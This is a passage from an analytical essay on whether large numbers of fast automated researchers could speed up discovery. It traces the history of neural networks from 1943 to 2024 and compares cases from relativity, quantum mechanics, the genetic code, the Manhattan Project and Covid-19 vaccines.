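Pretraining loss also fails to measure much of what later training adds. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's combined measure of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Researchers who judged ideas only by their effect on loss in small runs could therefore reject a method whose benefits appear after reinforcement learning.

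A mix of small and large experiments seems more realistic than only one kind. Suppose that in the 30-cycle project, 27 tests take 0.2 weeks each and the other three are large runs that take eight weeks each. Researchers who think at fifty times human speed would finish in 33 weeks, and the large runs would take up 24 of those weeks. Making the researchers even faster would save less than four weeks, while avoiding one large run would save eight.

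## What each step in the development of neural networks waited for

The 30-cycle project and the 12-stage discovery are invented, but neural networks developed through a real chain of steps with known dates. The chain runs from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some steps came within a year or two of the earlier steps they depended on, while others came decades later. The reasons for these delays matter because a million copies could have tried a neglected idea quickly, but they could not have trained a large network on a computer a million times too slow.

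### Training the hidden neurons

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a model neuron that adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Networks of these neurons could work out logical formulas, but they did not learn.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, published in 1958, added learning. It multiplies each input by a weight and changes the weights whenever its answer is wrong. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) recounts that the first version was a program on an IBM 704 computer, which the US Navy presented as a thinking machine. A single perceptron can't learn some simple rules, such as answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A second layer of neurons between the inputs and the output removes this limit, but the correct outputs of these hidden neurons aren't known. In *Principles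 of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt tried to pass error signals back to them with rules of thumb, but these worked poorly.

Backpropagation calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, a quantity called the gradient, which the training program needs to adjust the weights. Without backpropagation, the program could nudge one weight at a time and run the network again after each change, but with 10,000 weights that would take 10,000 extra runs for a single round of adjustments.

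Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward pass. Suppose a small increase in a weight raises its neuron's output by twice as much, each unit of that output raises the output of a neuron in the next layer by three units, and each of those units raises the error by half a unit. By the chain rule of calculus, the error rises by 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 times the change in the weight. The program starts from the error and works back through the layers, storing each product (0.5, then 1.5) to reuse for every weight further back. If a neuron affects the error by several routes, the program adds up the effects. According to Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

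This works only if a neuron's output changes smoothly. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron is either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Researchers had to replace the on/off step with a smooth curve, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) then showed that hidden neurons trained this way come to represent useful features of a task, and the method spread.

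### Deep networks and the 2012 breakthrough

Convolutional networks scan an image with small sets of weights, so they can detect a feature wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima built this structure into the neocognitron in 1979, drawing on studies of the visual cortex, but did not train it with backpropagation. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes.

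For most other purposes, adding hidden layers seemed to bring little benefit. Sepp Hochreiter explained why in a 1991 thesis. As the error signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the neuron's activation function. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so with weights of about 1, ten layers shrink the signal at least a million-fold (4<sup>10</sup> is about 1.05 million). The earliest layers then hardly learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Large weights can instead make the signal grow out of control. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their own output back in, are especially vulnerable because a sequence of 100 words acts like 100 layers.

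Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution in 1997, *Long Short-Term Memory* (LSTM). It uses a memory cell that keeps its content from one step to the next and adds to it, instead of recalculating it. The error signal passing back through the cell is multiplied by 1 at each step, so it doesn't fade. Small learned switches control what enters and leaves the cell.

By then, machine-learning researchers were losing interest in neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), says this was because a rival method, the support vector machine, had done better at reading digits. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, mainly blames equipment. Training a simple convolutional network on a 1990s workstation could take weeks, few tasks had large labelled datasets, and researchers had to write their own software.

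The computing power eventually came from graphics processors, or GPUs, which chip makers had developed for video games and film. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, calls this a fluke. GPUs are much better than ordinary processors at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues broke a digit-recognition record with plain backpropagation on a GPU. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

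The data came from the web. In 2009 Jia Deng and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Its annual competition used 1.3 million of them in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012 with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs. The share of images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses fell from 25% to 16%. LeCun notes that computer-vision researchers had largely ignored earlier record-breaking results. This time the team released its code, and within two years almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks.

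### From AlexNet to reasoning models

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in a translation network. For each word of the translation, the network calculates how relevant every word of the original sentence is, so it doesn't have to compress the whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers. A year later, Kaiming He and colleagues used residual connections to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Each block of layers adds a correction to its input rather than replacing it, which gives the error signal a direct route back, much as in an LSTM.

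*Attention Is All You Need* (Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which combines attention with residual connections and drops recurrence. Without recurrence, it can process all the words of a text at once during training, which suits GPUs. Large-scale pretraining teaches such a network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues showed with GPT-3 that a model trained this way could do many tasks from a few examples.

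In training on human feedback, people choose the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards outputs that people would prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 on simulated robots and video games, and Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in 2022. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers, for example in mathematics, and the model learns to write long chains of intermediate steps. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025.

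| Step | Date | What it needed from earlier steps | Main causes of delay | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model neuron | 1943 | Starting point | – | McCulloch and Pitts |
| Perceptron | 1958 | Model neuron | Missing idea (a learning rule), computing power | Rosenblatt; IISc Connect |
| Multi-layer networks | 1962–65 | Perceptron | Missing idea (how to train hidden neurons) | Rosenblatt; Schmidhuber |
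| Backpropagation | 1970; popular from 1986 | Multi-layer networks | Missing idea (smooth neurons), then lack of interest and computing power | Rumelhart and colleagues; Schmidhuber |
| Convolutional networks | 1979; with backpropagation 1989 | Multi-layer networks, then backpropagation | Lack of interest, computing power | Fukushima; LeCun and colleagues; Schmidhuber |
| Vanishing-gradient analysis | 1991 | Backpropagation | Missing idea | Hochreiter; Schmidhuber |
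| LSTM | 1995–97 | Vanishing-gradient analysis | Missing idea | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber |
| Training on GPUs | 2004–10 | Backpropagation | Computing power, software tools | Cireşan and colleagues; Hooker |
| ImageNet and AlexNet | 2009 and 2012 | Convolutional networks, training on GPUs | Data, computing power, lack of interest | Deng and colleagues; Krizhevsky and colleagues; LeCun |
| Attention | 2014 | LSTM-like translation networks | Missing idea, computing power | Bahdanau and colleagues |
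| Residual connections | 2015 | Vanishing-gradient analysis, training on GPUs | Computing power | He and colleagues |
| Transformer | 2017 | Attention, residual connections | Missing idea | Vaswani and colleagues |
| Large-scale pretraining | 2018–20 | Transformer | Computing power, data | Brown and colleagues |
| Training on human feedback | 2017; for GPT-3 2022 | Deep networks, then large-scale pretraining | Missing idea, then models good enough to benefit | Christiano and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
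| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | Large-scale pretraining | Missing know-how, models good enough to benefit | OpenAI; DeepSeek |

### The several inventors of backpropagation

Backpropagation is a useful test of what held the field back, because several people invented it long before it became popular. Control theorists were using the essential mathematics by the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in a 1970 master's thesis, as a way to track how rounding errors build up in long calculations. The thesis was in Finnish and didn't mention neural networks.

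Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for neural networks at Harvard in about 1971. Yuxi Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* recounts what happened next, largely from interviews with the people involved. Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work, and later thought it too simple for a doctorate. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, declined to support it because biologists said neurons were either on or off, and he thought contradicting them would look crazy. Werbos got the doctorate in 1974 by using backpropagation to forecast nationalism. A pattern-recognition expert let a copy of the thesis get buried on a desk, and page limits kept the appendix explaining the method out of a 1978 article.

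David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982, and David Parker and LeCun each published a version in 1985. A LessWrong post, *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI*, adds a 1974 Moscow book by Alexander Galushkin to the list. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues has four references, which include LeCun's work but not Linnainmaa's or Werbos's. Rumelhart later said he and his colleagues hadn't known of any precursors.

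Even people who knew about backpropagation were slow to use it. Hinton told Rumelhart that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and spent more than a year on a different kind of network. When that failed, Hinton asked ten students for a volunteer to program backpropagation. They all refused, partly because real neurons supposedly couldn't send each other precise numbers, so Hinton wrote the program in a weekend.

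So for most of the quarter century before 1986, the field had the idea but lacked people willing to try it. A company with many copies could have assigned a few of them to every unfashionable method. The first tests would have needed little computation. One of Hinton's used a network with eight inputs, three hidden neurons, eight outputs and 48 connections. Minsky complained that backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. For this network, that is about 15 million multiplications and additions, which the IBM 704 of the 1950s could have done in an hour or two.

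But copies of an AI researcher might have had the same blind spot. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single neurons with a smooth measure of error around 1960, then spent years failing to train two layers because they kept the neurons' on–off outputs. Widrow recalled that they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Rosenblatt and Minsky also took on–off neurons for granted. Ten copies trained on the literature of 1965 could easily have refused for the same reason as Hinton's ten students.

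A small test is also useful only if someone interprets the result correctly. Hinton nearly gave up on backpropagation again after that first small experiment because the hidden neurons hadn't formed the pattern he expected. Only then did he notice that the error was zero.

Copies would have had a clearer advantage in connecting work from different fields. The mathematics was available in control theory and numerical analysis, but few neural-network researchers read either. In *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) found that machine-learning researchers still took little from automatic differentiation, the field that had developed the more general method. A model trained on both literatures would be much more likely to notice that they described the same mathematics.

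### Steps that could have come in another order

Many of the steps in the table did not depend on each other. Fukushima published the convolutional structure two years before Werbos published the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks. Convolutional networks and LSTMs developed in parallel, as did attention and residual connections. Collecting and labeling the ImageNet photographs required the web and many people, but not a neural network. The first papers on the transformer and on learning from human preferences appeared in the same month, June 2017.

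Some steps also came long after they became possible. Hochreiter's analysis needed only backpropagation and some algebra, so somebody could have done it in the 1970s. Residual connections appear in a diagram in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, according to Yuxi Liu, though they were of little use until researchers could train very deep networks.

The longest chain in the table has ten steps: the model neuron, the perceptron, multi-layer networks, backpropagation, the vanishing-gradient analysis, LSTM, attention, the transformer, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Human feedback is not in the chain because DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 to reason without it.

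Ten steps is probably more than the minimum. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent network, but the transformer works without recurrence, so researchers might have found attention without LSTMs. They might also have reached multi-layer networks through control theory and skipped the perceptron. The longest chain would then have eight steps and run through residual connections instead. With 15 steps in the table and eight to ten in the longest chain, on average fewer than two could have gone on at once. But each step included many smaller tasks that many people could share.

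### How the eighty years divide

The table below lists the main landmarks in order over the 81 years from 1943 to 2024. For each interval, we roughly estimate how much of the time is due to the need for new ideas, the field's failure to use ideas already published, and the need for equipment, which includes computing power, data and software. The dates are known, but the division is a matter of judgment.

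| Interval | Years | New ideas | Unused ideas | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–58, to the perceptron | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 1958–70, to Linnainmaa's thesis | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1970–86, to wide use of backpropagation | 16 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1986–89, to LeCun's digit network | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1989–2012, to AlexNet | 23 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2012–17, to the transformer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–24, to reasoning models | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
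| Total | 81 | 30 | 21 | 30 |

On this estimate, new ideas and equipment each account for about three eighths of the time, and unused ideas for about a quarter.

The classification is least certain for the period before 1986. LeCun argues that on–off neurons were popular largely because multiplication was so slow, and that smooth neurons became practical only when workstations could do nearly a million multiplications and additions a second. If so, the 18 years of unused ideas before 1986 belong under equipment, and the equipment total rises from 30 years to 48. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a journalist who, in 1989, also credited the revival to cheap memory and greater computing power, along with better learning rules. But if a few small demonstrations would have won people over, the six years of equipment delay between 1970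 and 1986 count as unused ideas, and the equipment total falls to 24 instead.

The reason for the long wait between 1989 and 2012 is clearer: computers were too slow. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network in 2022 and counted the operations it needed. The forward pass takes about 64,000 multiplications and additions per image, and the network was shown an image 167,693 times during training. With the backward pass included, training took about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, which kept a workstation busy for three days in 1989. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, ten million times as many. The 1989 workstation would have needed about 80,000 years.

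Karpathy also tested how far later ideas could have made up for the slow computer. A better error measure, a newer training method, slightly shifted copies of the images, and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) cut the network's mistakes on 2,007 test images from 82 to 32. He then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

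Researchers invented LSTMs and dropout while computers were getting faster, so these inventions added little to the wait. If fast computers had arrived in 1989, the field might have needed more than five years to find the ideas that made deep networks work well. The estimate of 30 years for new ideas is therefore probably too low for a world where equipment was never scarce.

### A million researchers in 1965

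Suppose a company in 1965 had a million researchers as good as the best of the time, but only the computers of the time. The fastest, the Control Data 6600, cost millions of dollars and did roughly a million arithmetic operations a second in practice. It could have trained LeCun's digit network in about 14 hours with an efficient program, or a few days with an inefficient one. The threshold LeCun gave for smooth neurons to be practical was therefore nearly within reach, though not on a machine that an ordinary researcher could use all day.

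If we generously assume that the company could use 20,000 computers, each doing 100,000 operations a second, together they would do about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a year. That is enough to train about 1.3 million of the digit networks, or roughly one for each researcher. Training AlexNet once would take all the machines about eight years, even if they shared the work perfectly. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, would take more than a billion years.

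The researchers could still have made much of the conceptual progress of the next three decades. The mathematics of backpropagation was already in print, as were the studies of the visual cortex that inspired Fukushima. The vanishing-gradient analysis can be done with pen and paper, and small networks are enough to show that LSTMs, dropout and training on shifted images help. A million people could have labelled 1.3 million photographs in a few minutes. With good coordination, the company might have reached the ideas of the late 1990s and had machines that read postcodes within five or ten years.

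A company that tested all these ideas in 1965 would have had much more trouble with the later steps, and would probably have rejected the ideas that mattered most. Karpathy built a tiny transformer with about as many weights as the convolutional digit network and couldn't get it to perform as well. Other later inventions, such as residual connections, become useful only in much larger networks.

Special-purpose machines might have helped, but a computer engineer in a LessWrong discussion of *the perceptron controversy* thought they would have been unavoidably expensive. A neural network uses every weight for every output, whereas the small programs in control systems could reuse the same few circuits. Another commenter replied that 1960s hardware could have trained TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program of the 1990s that needed about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. The commenter estimated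 that training would take about a day on $10,000 of 1970 hardware, but this assumes a price of one dollar for a million operations a second, which is far too low. The Control Data 6600 would have needed about 230 days. The commenter also proposed a magnetic-core machine that updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, which would have taken about two days.

Later attempts at special hardware had mixed results. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip that ran a trained digit network about 500 times as fast as the best workstations, but they dropped it in favour of software on more flexible chips. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, was intended partly for neural networks, but its designer, Danny Hillis, told Web of Stories that it was still thousands of times too slow for them. To get much beyond the ideas of the 1990s, the million researchers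 would have had to speed up the development of computer chips, which has its own long chain of steps.

### A history told by the winners

The people who wrote this history mostly took part in it, and they disagree about who and what mattered. MIT Technology Review traced nearly every AI achievement of the previous decade to Hinton's work in some way. Schmidhuber's survey gives much more space to other inventors, though he admits a bias towards his own group. IISc Connect blames much of the delay after Rosenblatt on a scientific rivalry, in which Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of perceptrons in 1969. Schmidhuber finds it surprising that a book about single-layer networks discouraged anyone, since others had already trained deeper ones.

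The number of steps also depends on who counts them. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks between the 1950s and 2024, while Schmidhuber's survey has more than twenty dated headings for the period up to 2014. Dividing the history more finely adds steps without changing how long anything took, so the years are better evidence than the number of steps.

The links between steps are also less certain than the dates. In 2006 and 2007, researchers got deep networks to work by first training each layer on unlabelled data. Hinton's talk abstract *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* presented this as a way around both the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of adjusting the weights. A dependency graph drawn in 2008 would probably have shown layer-by-layer pretraining as an essential step. Two years later, Cireşan and colleagues broke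 the digit-recognition record without it, and most prize-winning networks up to 2014 did not use it either. Some links that look essential now may have been just as avoidable. We can't tell which ones from the historical record, because it has no dates for routes that nobody tried.

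## Other paradigms, and projects that were hurried

In some other fields, several groups tried different routes at once, or a government paid for every route, so the histories of those fields give a better idea of what extra people can do.

### General relativity: one person's mistake

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is a standard example of a paradigm that one person had to think through alone, and Soares used it as one. Einstein's chain of reasoning began in 1907, when he realised that someone in free fall doesn't feel gravity, so gravity and acceleration must be closely related. By August 1912 he had concluded that gravity comes from the curvature of space and time. He still needed the field equations, which describe how matter produces that curvature.

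Einstein didn't know the right mathematics, so he asked Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who had become a mathematician. According to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023), Grossmann came back the next day with the answer. This step was quick because Bernhard Riemann and others had developed the geometry of curved spaces over the previous sixty years, for reasons of their own.

Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, shows that Einstein and Grossmann came within "a hair's breadth" of the final theory. Late in 1912, Einstein wrote down equations that are correct for weak gravity but rejected them, partly because they made space slightly curved even around a weak, unchanging source of gravity. He was sure that space had to be flat there, although he had warned in an earlier paper that this assumption might be wrong. In 1913 he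 and Grossmann published a different theory, the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which Einstein defended for more than two years.

Colleagues could have caught the mistake sooner. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated how the *Entwurf* theory would affect Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had measured an unexplained drift of 43 seconds of arc per century, and the theory gave only about 18. Einstein also believed the theory treated rotation as equivalent to a gravitational field. When he checked this again in September 1915, he found it did not. Anyone who had learned the mathematics could have done the rotation check in 1913, and automated researchers should be good at this kind of work.

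However, Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, give two reasons to doubt that more people would have saved all of the lost time. The first is that another outstanding researcher, the mathematician David Hilbert, adopted an error of Einstein's along with the *Entwurf* theory. Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the theory in the summer of 1915 and presented his own field equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final ones. But the page proofs of Hilbert's paper show that he still accepted Einstein's faulty argument that the equations could not hold in every coordinate system. The second is that the detour was partly productive, because, they argue, Einstein used the *Entwurf* theory as scaffolding for the final equations.

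These disagreements give a rough range for how long the chain had to be. Between 1907 and 1911, Einstein worked mainly on quantum problems and published nothing on gravity. If those years and the *Entwurf* period are left out, the theory took about a year and a half of concentrated work. If the *Entwurf* theory was a necessary step, the work took more than four years.

### Quantum mechanics: several groups at once

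Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, took much longer to develop and involved more people. *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics* (Joas, 2025) contrasts relativity, which centred on Einstein, with a quantum revolution that had several centres. The main steps are listed below, and *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (Küçük, 2025) covers most of them.

| Date | Step | What it built on |
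|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Max Planck's formula for the radiation from hot objects | Precise measurements of that radiation |
| 1905 | Einstein's proposal that light comes in fixed amounts, or quanta | Work on radiation |
| 1913 | Niels Bohr's atom, in which electrons can have only certain orbits | Quanta, and the discovery of the atomic nucleus in 1911 |
| 1924 | Louis de Broglie's proposal that particles behave like waves | Light quanta, special relativity |
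| 1925 | Matrix mechanics, the first complete version of the theory | Failures of Bohr's atom |
| 1926 | Wave mechanics, a second version | De Broglie's waves |
| 1927 | The uncertainty principle and a common mathematical framework | Matrix and wave mechanics |

By the early 1920s, Bohr's theory was in trouble because it could not accurately predict the light from any atom more complicated than helium with one electron removed (*Demythologizing quantum history*, Physics Today, 2025). On 29 July 1925 Werner Heisenberg submitted an obscure paper that proposed new rules for calculating with quantum quantities. He had so little confidence in it that he let Max Born decide whether it was worth publishing. Born and Pascual Jordan recognised that they could rewrite the rules with matrices, a kind of mathematics Heisenberg had never learned. They submitted their version on 27 September, 60 days after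 Heisenberg's, and the three men finished a full account by 16 November.

Einstein's error lasted years, while Heisenberg's colleagues fixed the main weakness of his paper in two months. The extra people helped in Heisenberg's case because they knew different things. Erwin Schrödinger also developed wave mechanics from de Broglie's work, without needing to wait for Heisenberg's, so physicists had two independent routes to the same theory.

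Once the theory existed, hundreds of researchers could use it. Physics Today counts almost 200 papers that advanced or applied it between 1925 and 1927, while a talk abstract from UBC Chemistry gives more than 200 in the first 18 months, most of them by scientists under 30. In 1926, for example, Lucy Mensing applied the theory to two-atom molecules. Some of the work was duplicated. Carl Eckart, in California, argued that the matrix and wave versions were equivalent three months after Schrödinger did. Working in the same city also did not ensure that people combined their knowledge. John von Neumann built the common mathematical framework in Göttingen, where Born's group worked, but *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) reports that the city's physicists and mathematicians apparently had little contact.

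Most of these people joined after the breakthrough, so their number doesn't explain why it took 25 years. According to Joas, only a handful of institutions worked on quantum theory before 1925. A larger field might have made the breakthrough sooner, but some of the time was spent waiting for experiments. For example, many physicists rejected light quanta, which Einstein proposed in 1905, until Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments of 1923.

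### The genetic code: eight years of theory and one experiment

In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues found that DNA could pass on inherited traits in bacteria. Many biologists still thought genes were made of protein, because proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid and DNA from only four kinds of base. An experiment with viruses in 1952 and the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 established that genes are made of DNA. The next problem was to work out the genetic code, the rule connecting 64 possible triplets of bases to 20 amino acids (Tamura, 2016, *The Genetic Code*).

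At first, a group of brilliant theorists tried to find the genetic code by reasoning. The physicist George Gamow founded a club for them with 20 members, one for each amino acid. In 1957 Francis Crick and two colleagues proposed an elegant but incorrect code in which it is always clear where each triplet starts. This rules out the four triplets that repeat one base, such as UUU. The other 60 form 20 groups of three rotations, such as ACU, CUA and UAC, and the code can use only one from each group. That leaves exactly 20 triplets for the 20 amino acids.

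Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, who were not in the club, found the first code word in 1961. They had an extract of bacterial cells that made proteins when given RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genes to the cell's protein-making machinery. As *Understanding biochemistry* describes, they added artificial RNA made only of the base U and got a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. So UUU, which Crick's code had excluded, stands for phenylalanine. More theorists would probably not have helped, because many codes were logically possible. The experiment could not have come much earlier, because biochemists had only recently learned to make such extracts from bacteria.

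After 1961 the work was much easier to divide. RNA made from a random mixture of A and C produced proteins with only six amino acids, but this could not show which triplet stood for which amino acid, because triplets such as AAC, ACA and CAA contain the same bases in a different order. Har Gobind Khorana's group then made RNA with known repeating sequences. Khorana had developed practical ways to make RNA's building blocks in the mid-1950s and turned to the code after the 1961 experiment (Sakmar, 2012, *Har Gobind Khorana (1922–2011)*). In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to test one triplet at a time. The rest of the problem could then be split into up to 64 separate tests, and the code was complete by 1966 (Valášek, Lukeš and Paris, 2023, *Stops making sense*).

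Competition could also slow publication. In 1961 two teams, one led by Sydney Brenner and the other by James Watson, isolated messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions. Watson initially asked Brenner to withdraw a paper to allow time for more checks, according to *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life*. The two papers finally appeared in the same month.

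### The Manhattan Project: paying for every route

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began with most of the basic physics in place. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history (Gosling, 2010), physicists knew by mid-1941 that a uranium nucleus can split and release neutrons that split others. They also knew that uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium, which a reactor can make from ordinary uranium, split most easily. A British committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb.

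Nobody knew how to produce that much. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest. In May 1942 the programme's advisers could not tell which of four production methods would work best, so they recommended developing all four, and the programme later added a fifth.

| Method | Principle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends the path of lighter atoms more | Repeated breakdowns in 1943–44, then produced weapon-grade uranium |
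| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier more easily | No good enough barrier for two years, then supplied partly enriched uranium |
| Centrifuge | Spinning separates lighter and heavier gas | Cancelled in November 1942 because parts kept failing |
| Plutonium reactor | Neutrons turn common uranium into plutonium | Supplied the July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules collect near a hot wall | Passed over in 1940, added in 1944, supplied slightly enriched uranium |

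The programme had treated the methods as rivals, but by early 1945 it was running the three working enrichment processes together, with the partly enriched output of some plants feeding others. Paying for several methods had raised the chance that one would succeed, and it also allowed a combination that nobody had planned. The advisers still made some bad choices. They had dismissed thermal diffusion, and they cancelled the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

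The managers also started steps before they had the results those steps depended on. On 1 December 1942, they ordered the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building plutonium facilities, one day before Enrico Fermi's reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. They skipped pilot plants for uranium enrichment. As a result, rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the electromagnetic plant's magnets, and the plant's first four production units did not all run together until April 1944, four months late.

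For plutonium, the project did build a pilot reactor. Its first samples showed that reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that would make the planned gun-type bomb go off too early, so the project dropped that design in July 1944. The full-scale reactors delivered no plutonium until February 1945. Without the pilot reactor, the designers would have learned about the problem roughly half a year later and probably missed the July 1945 test date.

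By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion, and well over 600,000 people had worked on it, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. The money let the project build factories before anyone knew whether they would work, but some problems appeared only at full scale. In September 1944, the first large reactor shut down within two days of starting because it had produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. Fortunately, DuPont had left room for extra fuel. Used fuel also had to sit for several weeks while its radioactivity fell, whatever the budget.

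The discovery of nuclear fission went differently. Fermi split uranium nuclei in 1934 without realising it, and for the next four years physicists and chemists in several countries tried to identify what he had made. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took this seriously until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products in December 1938. Several laboratories had worked on the problem at once, but most assumed that a nucleus could lose only small fragments, and ten thousand copies of one physicist might well have all assumed the same thing.

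### Covid-19 vaccines: 342 days

The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop, compared with ten years or more for most earlier vaccines. Moderna's vaccine received US emergency authorisation on 18 December 2020, just over eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 2 |
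| Making the vaccine and giving it to the first volunteer | 63 |
| Early trials, until the final trial began | 133 |
| Final trial and authorisation | 144 |

The 63 days come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Companies usually build production lines only after trials succeed, but under Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, large-scale manufacturing started alongside laboratory work and trials, as *Maintaining Warp Speed* explains. The government put more than $18 billion into development and advance purchases, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, so companies would not bear the whole loss if a vaccine failed. It also backed several types of vaccine at once. By June 2020 there were more than 100 candidates worldwide, and by the end of the year ten had some form of authorisation. Merck, one of the most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both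 of its candidates.

Trial phases overlapped too, but *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development in the UK* notes that a later phase could start only after the earlier one had produced enough safety data. In the final trial, adding volunteers could shorten only part of the wait. Researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, so a trial twice as large would have collected the same number of infections in about half the time. But Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and US regulators wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after the second. The dosing interval and follow-up would have taken about three months even if every volunteer had received the first dose on the same day.

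Much of the science already existed. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* describes how research on two related diseases, SARS and MERS, had shown that the spike protein on the virus's surface was the right target. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA, the molecule that Brenner's and Watson's teams isolated in 1961. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found how to change it to cause less inflammation. The vaccine took one year to make, after almost sixty years of science counting from 1961. A perfect automated designer would have saved only two days of Moderna's schedule, unless it could also have replaced some of the testing.

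### Finding principles and using them

Across these cases, extra people and money helped most once researchers could list what to try. They could build four kinds of plant, test 64 triplets or fund several types of vaccine without waiting for a new idea. They had much less success when the obstacle was an assumption nearly everyone shared, as with fission, or an experiment nobody could do yet, as with the genetic code. Neural networks fit this pattern fairly well. For decades, few researchers questioned the on–off neuron, but once AlexNet won in 2012, thousands of people could improve on it.

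Quantum mechanics is the strongest case against a simple division between slow discovery and fast engineering. Its principles changed completely within about two years, and having several groups with different training clearly helped. The plutonium bomb is a weaker counterexample because the discoveries it required were within known physics. After the gun-type design failed, the Los Alamos laboratory had to compress a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, a method that seemed unlikely to work in the summer of 1944. The laboratory reorganised its staff around the problem and tested a bomb a year later.

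Funding has also failed to speed up projects that looked like engineering. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and many trials later, no vaccine had been licensed. The virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells, and researchers did not know how to produce lasting protection against it. It can be hard to tell before the work starts whether a project needs a new principle.

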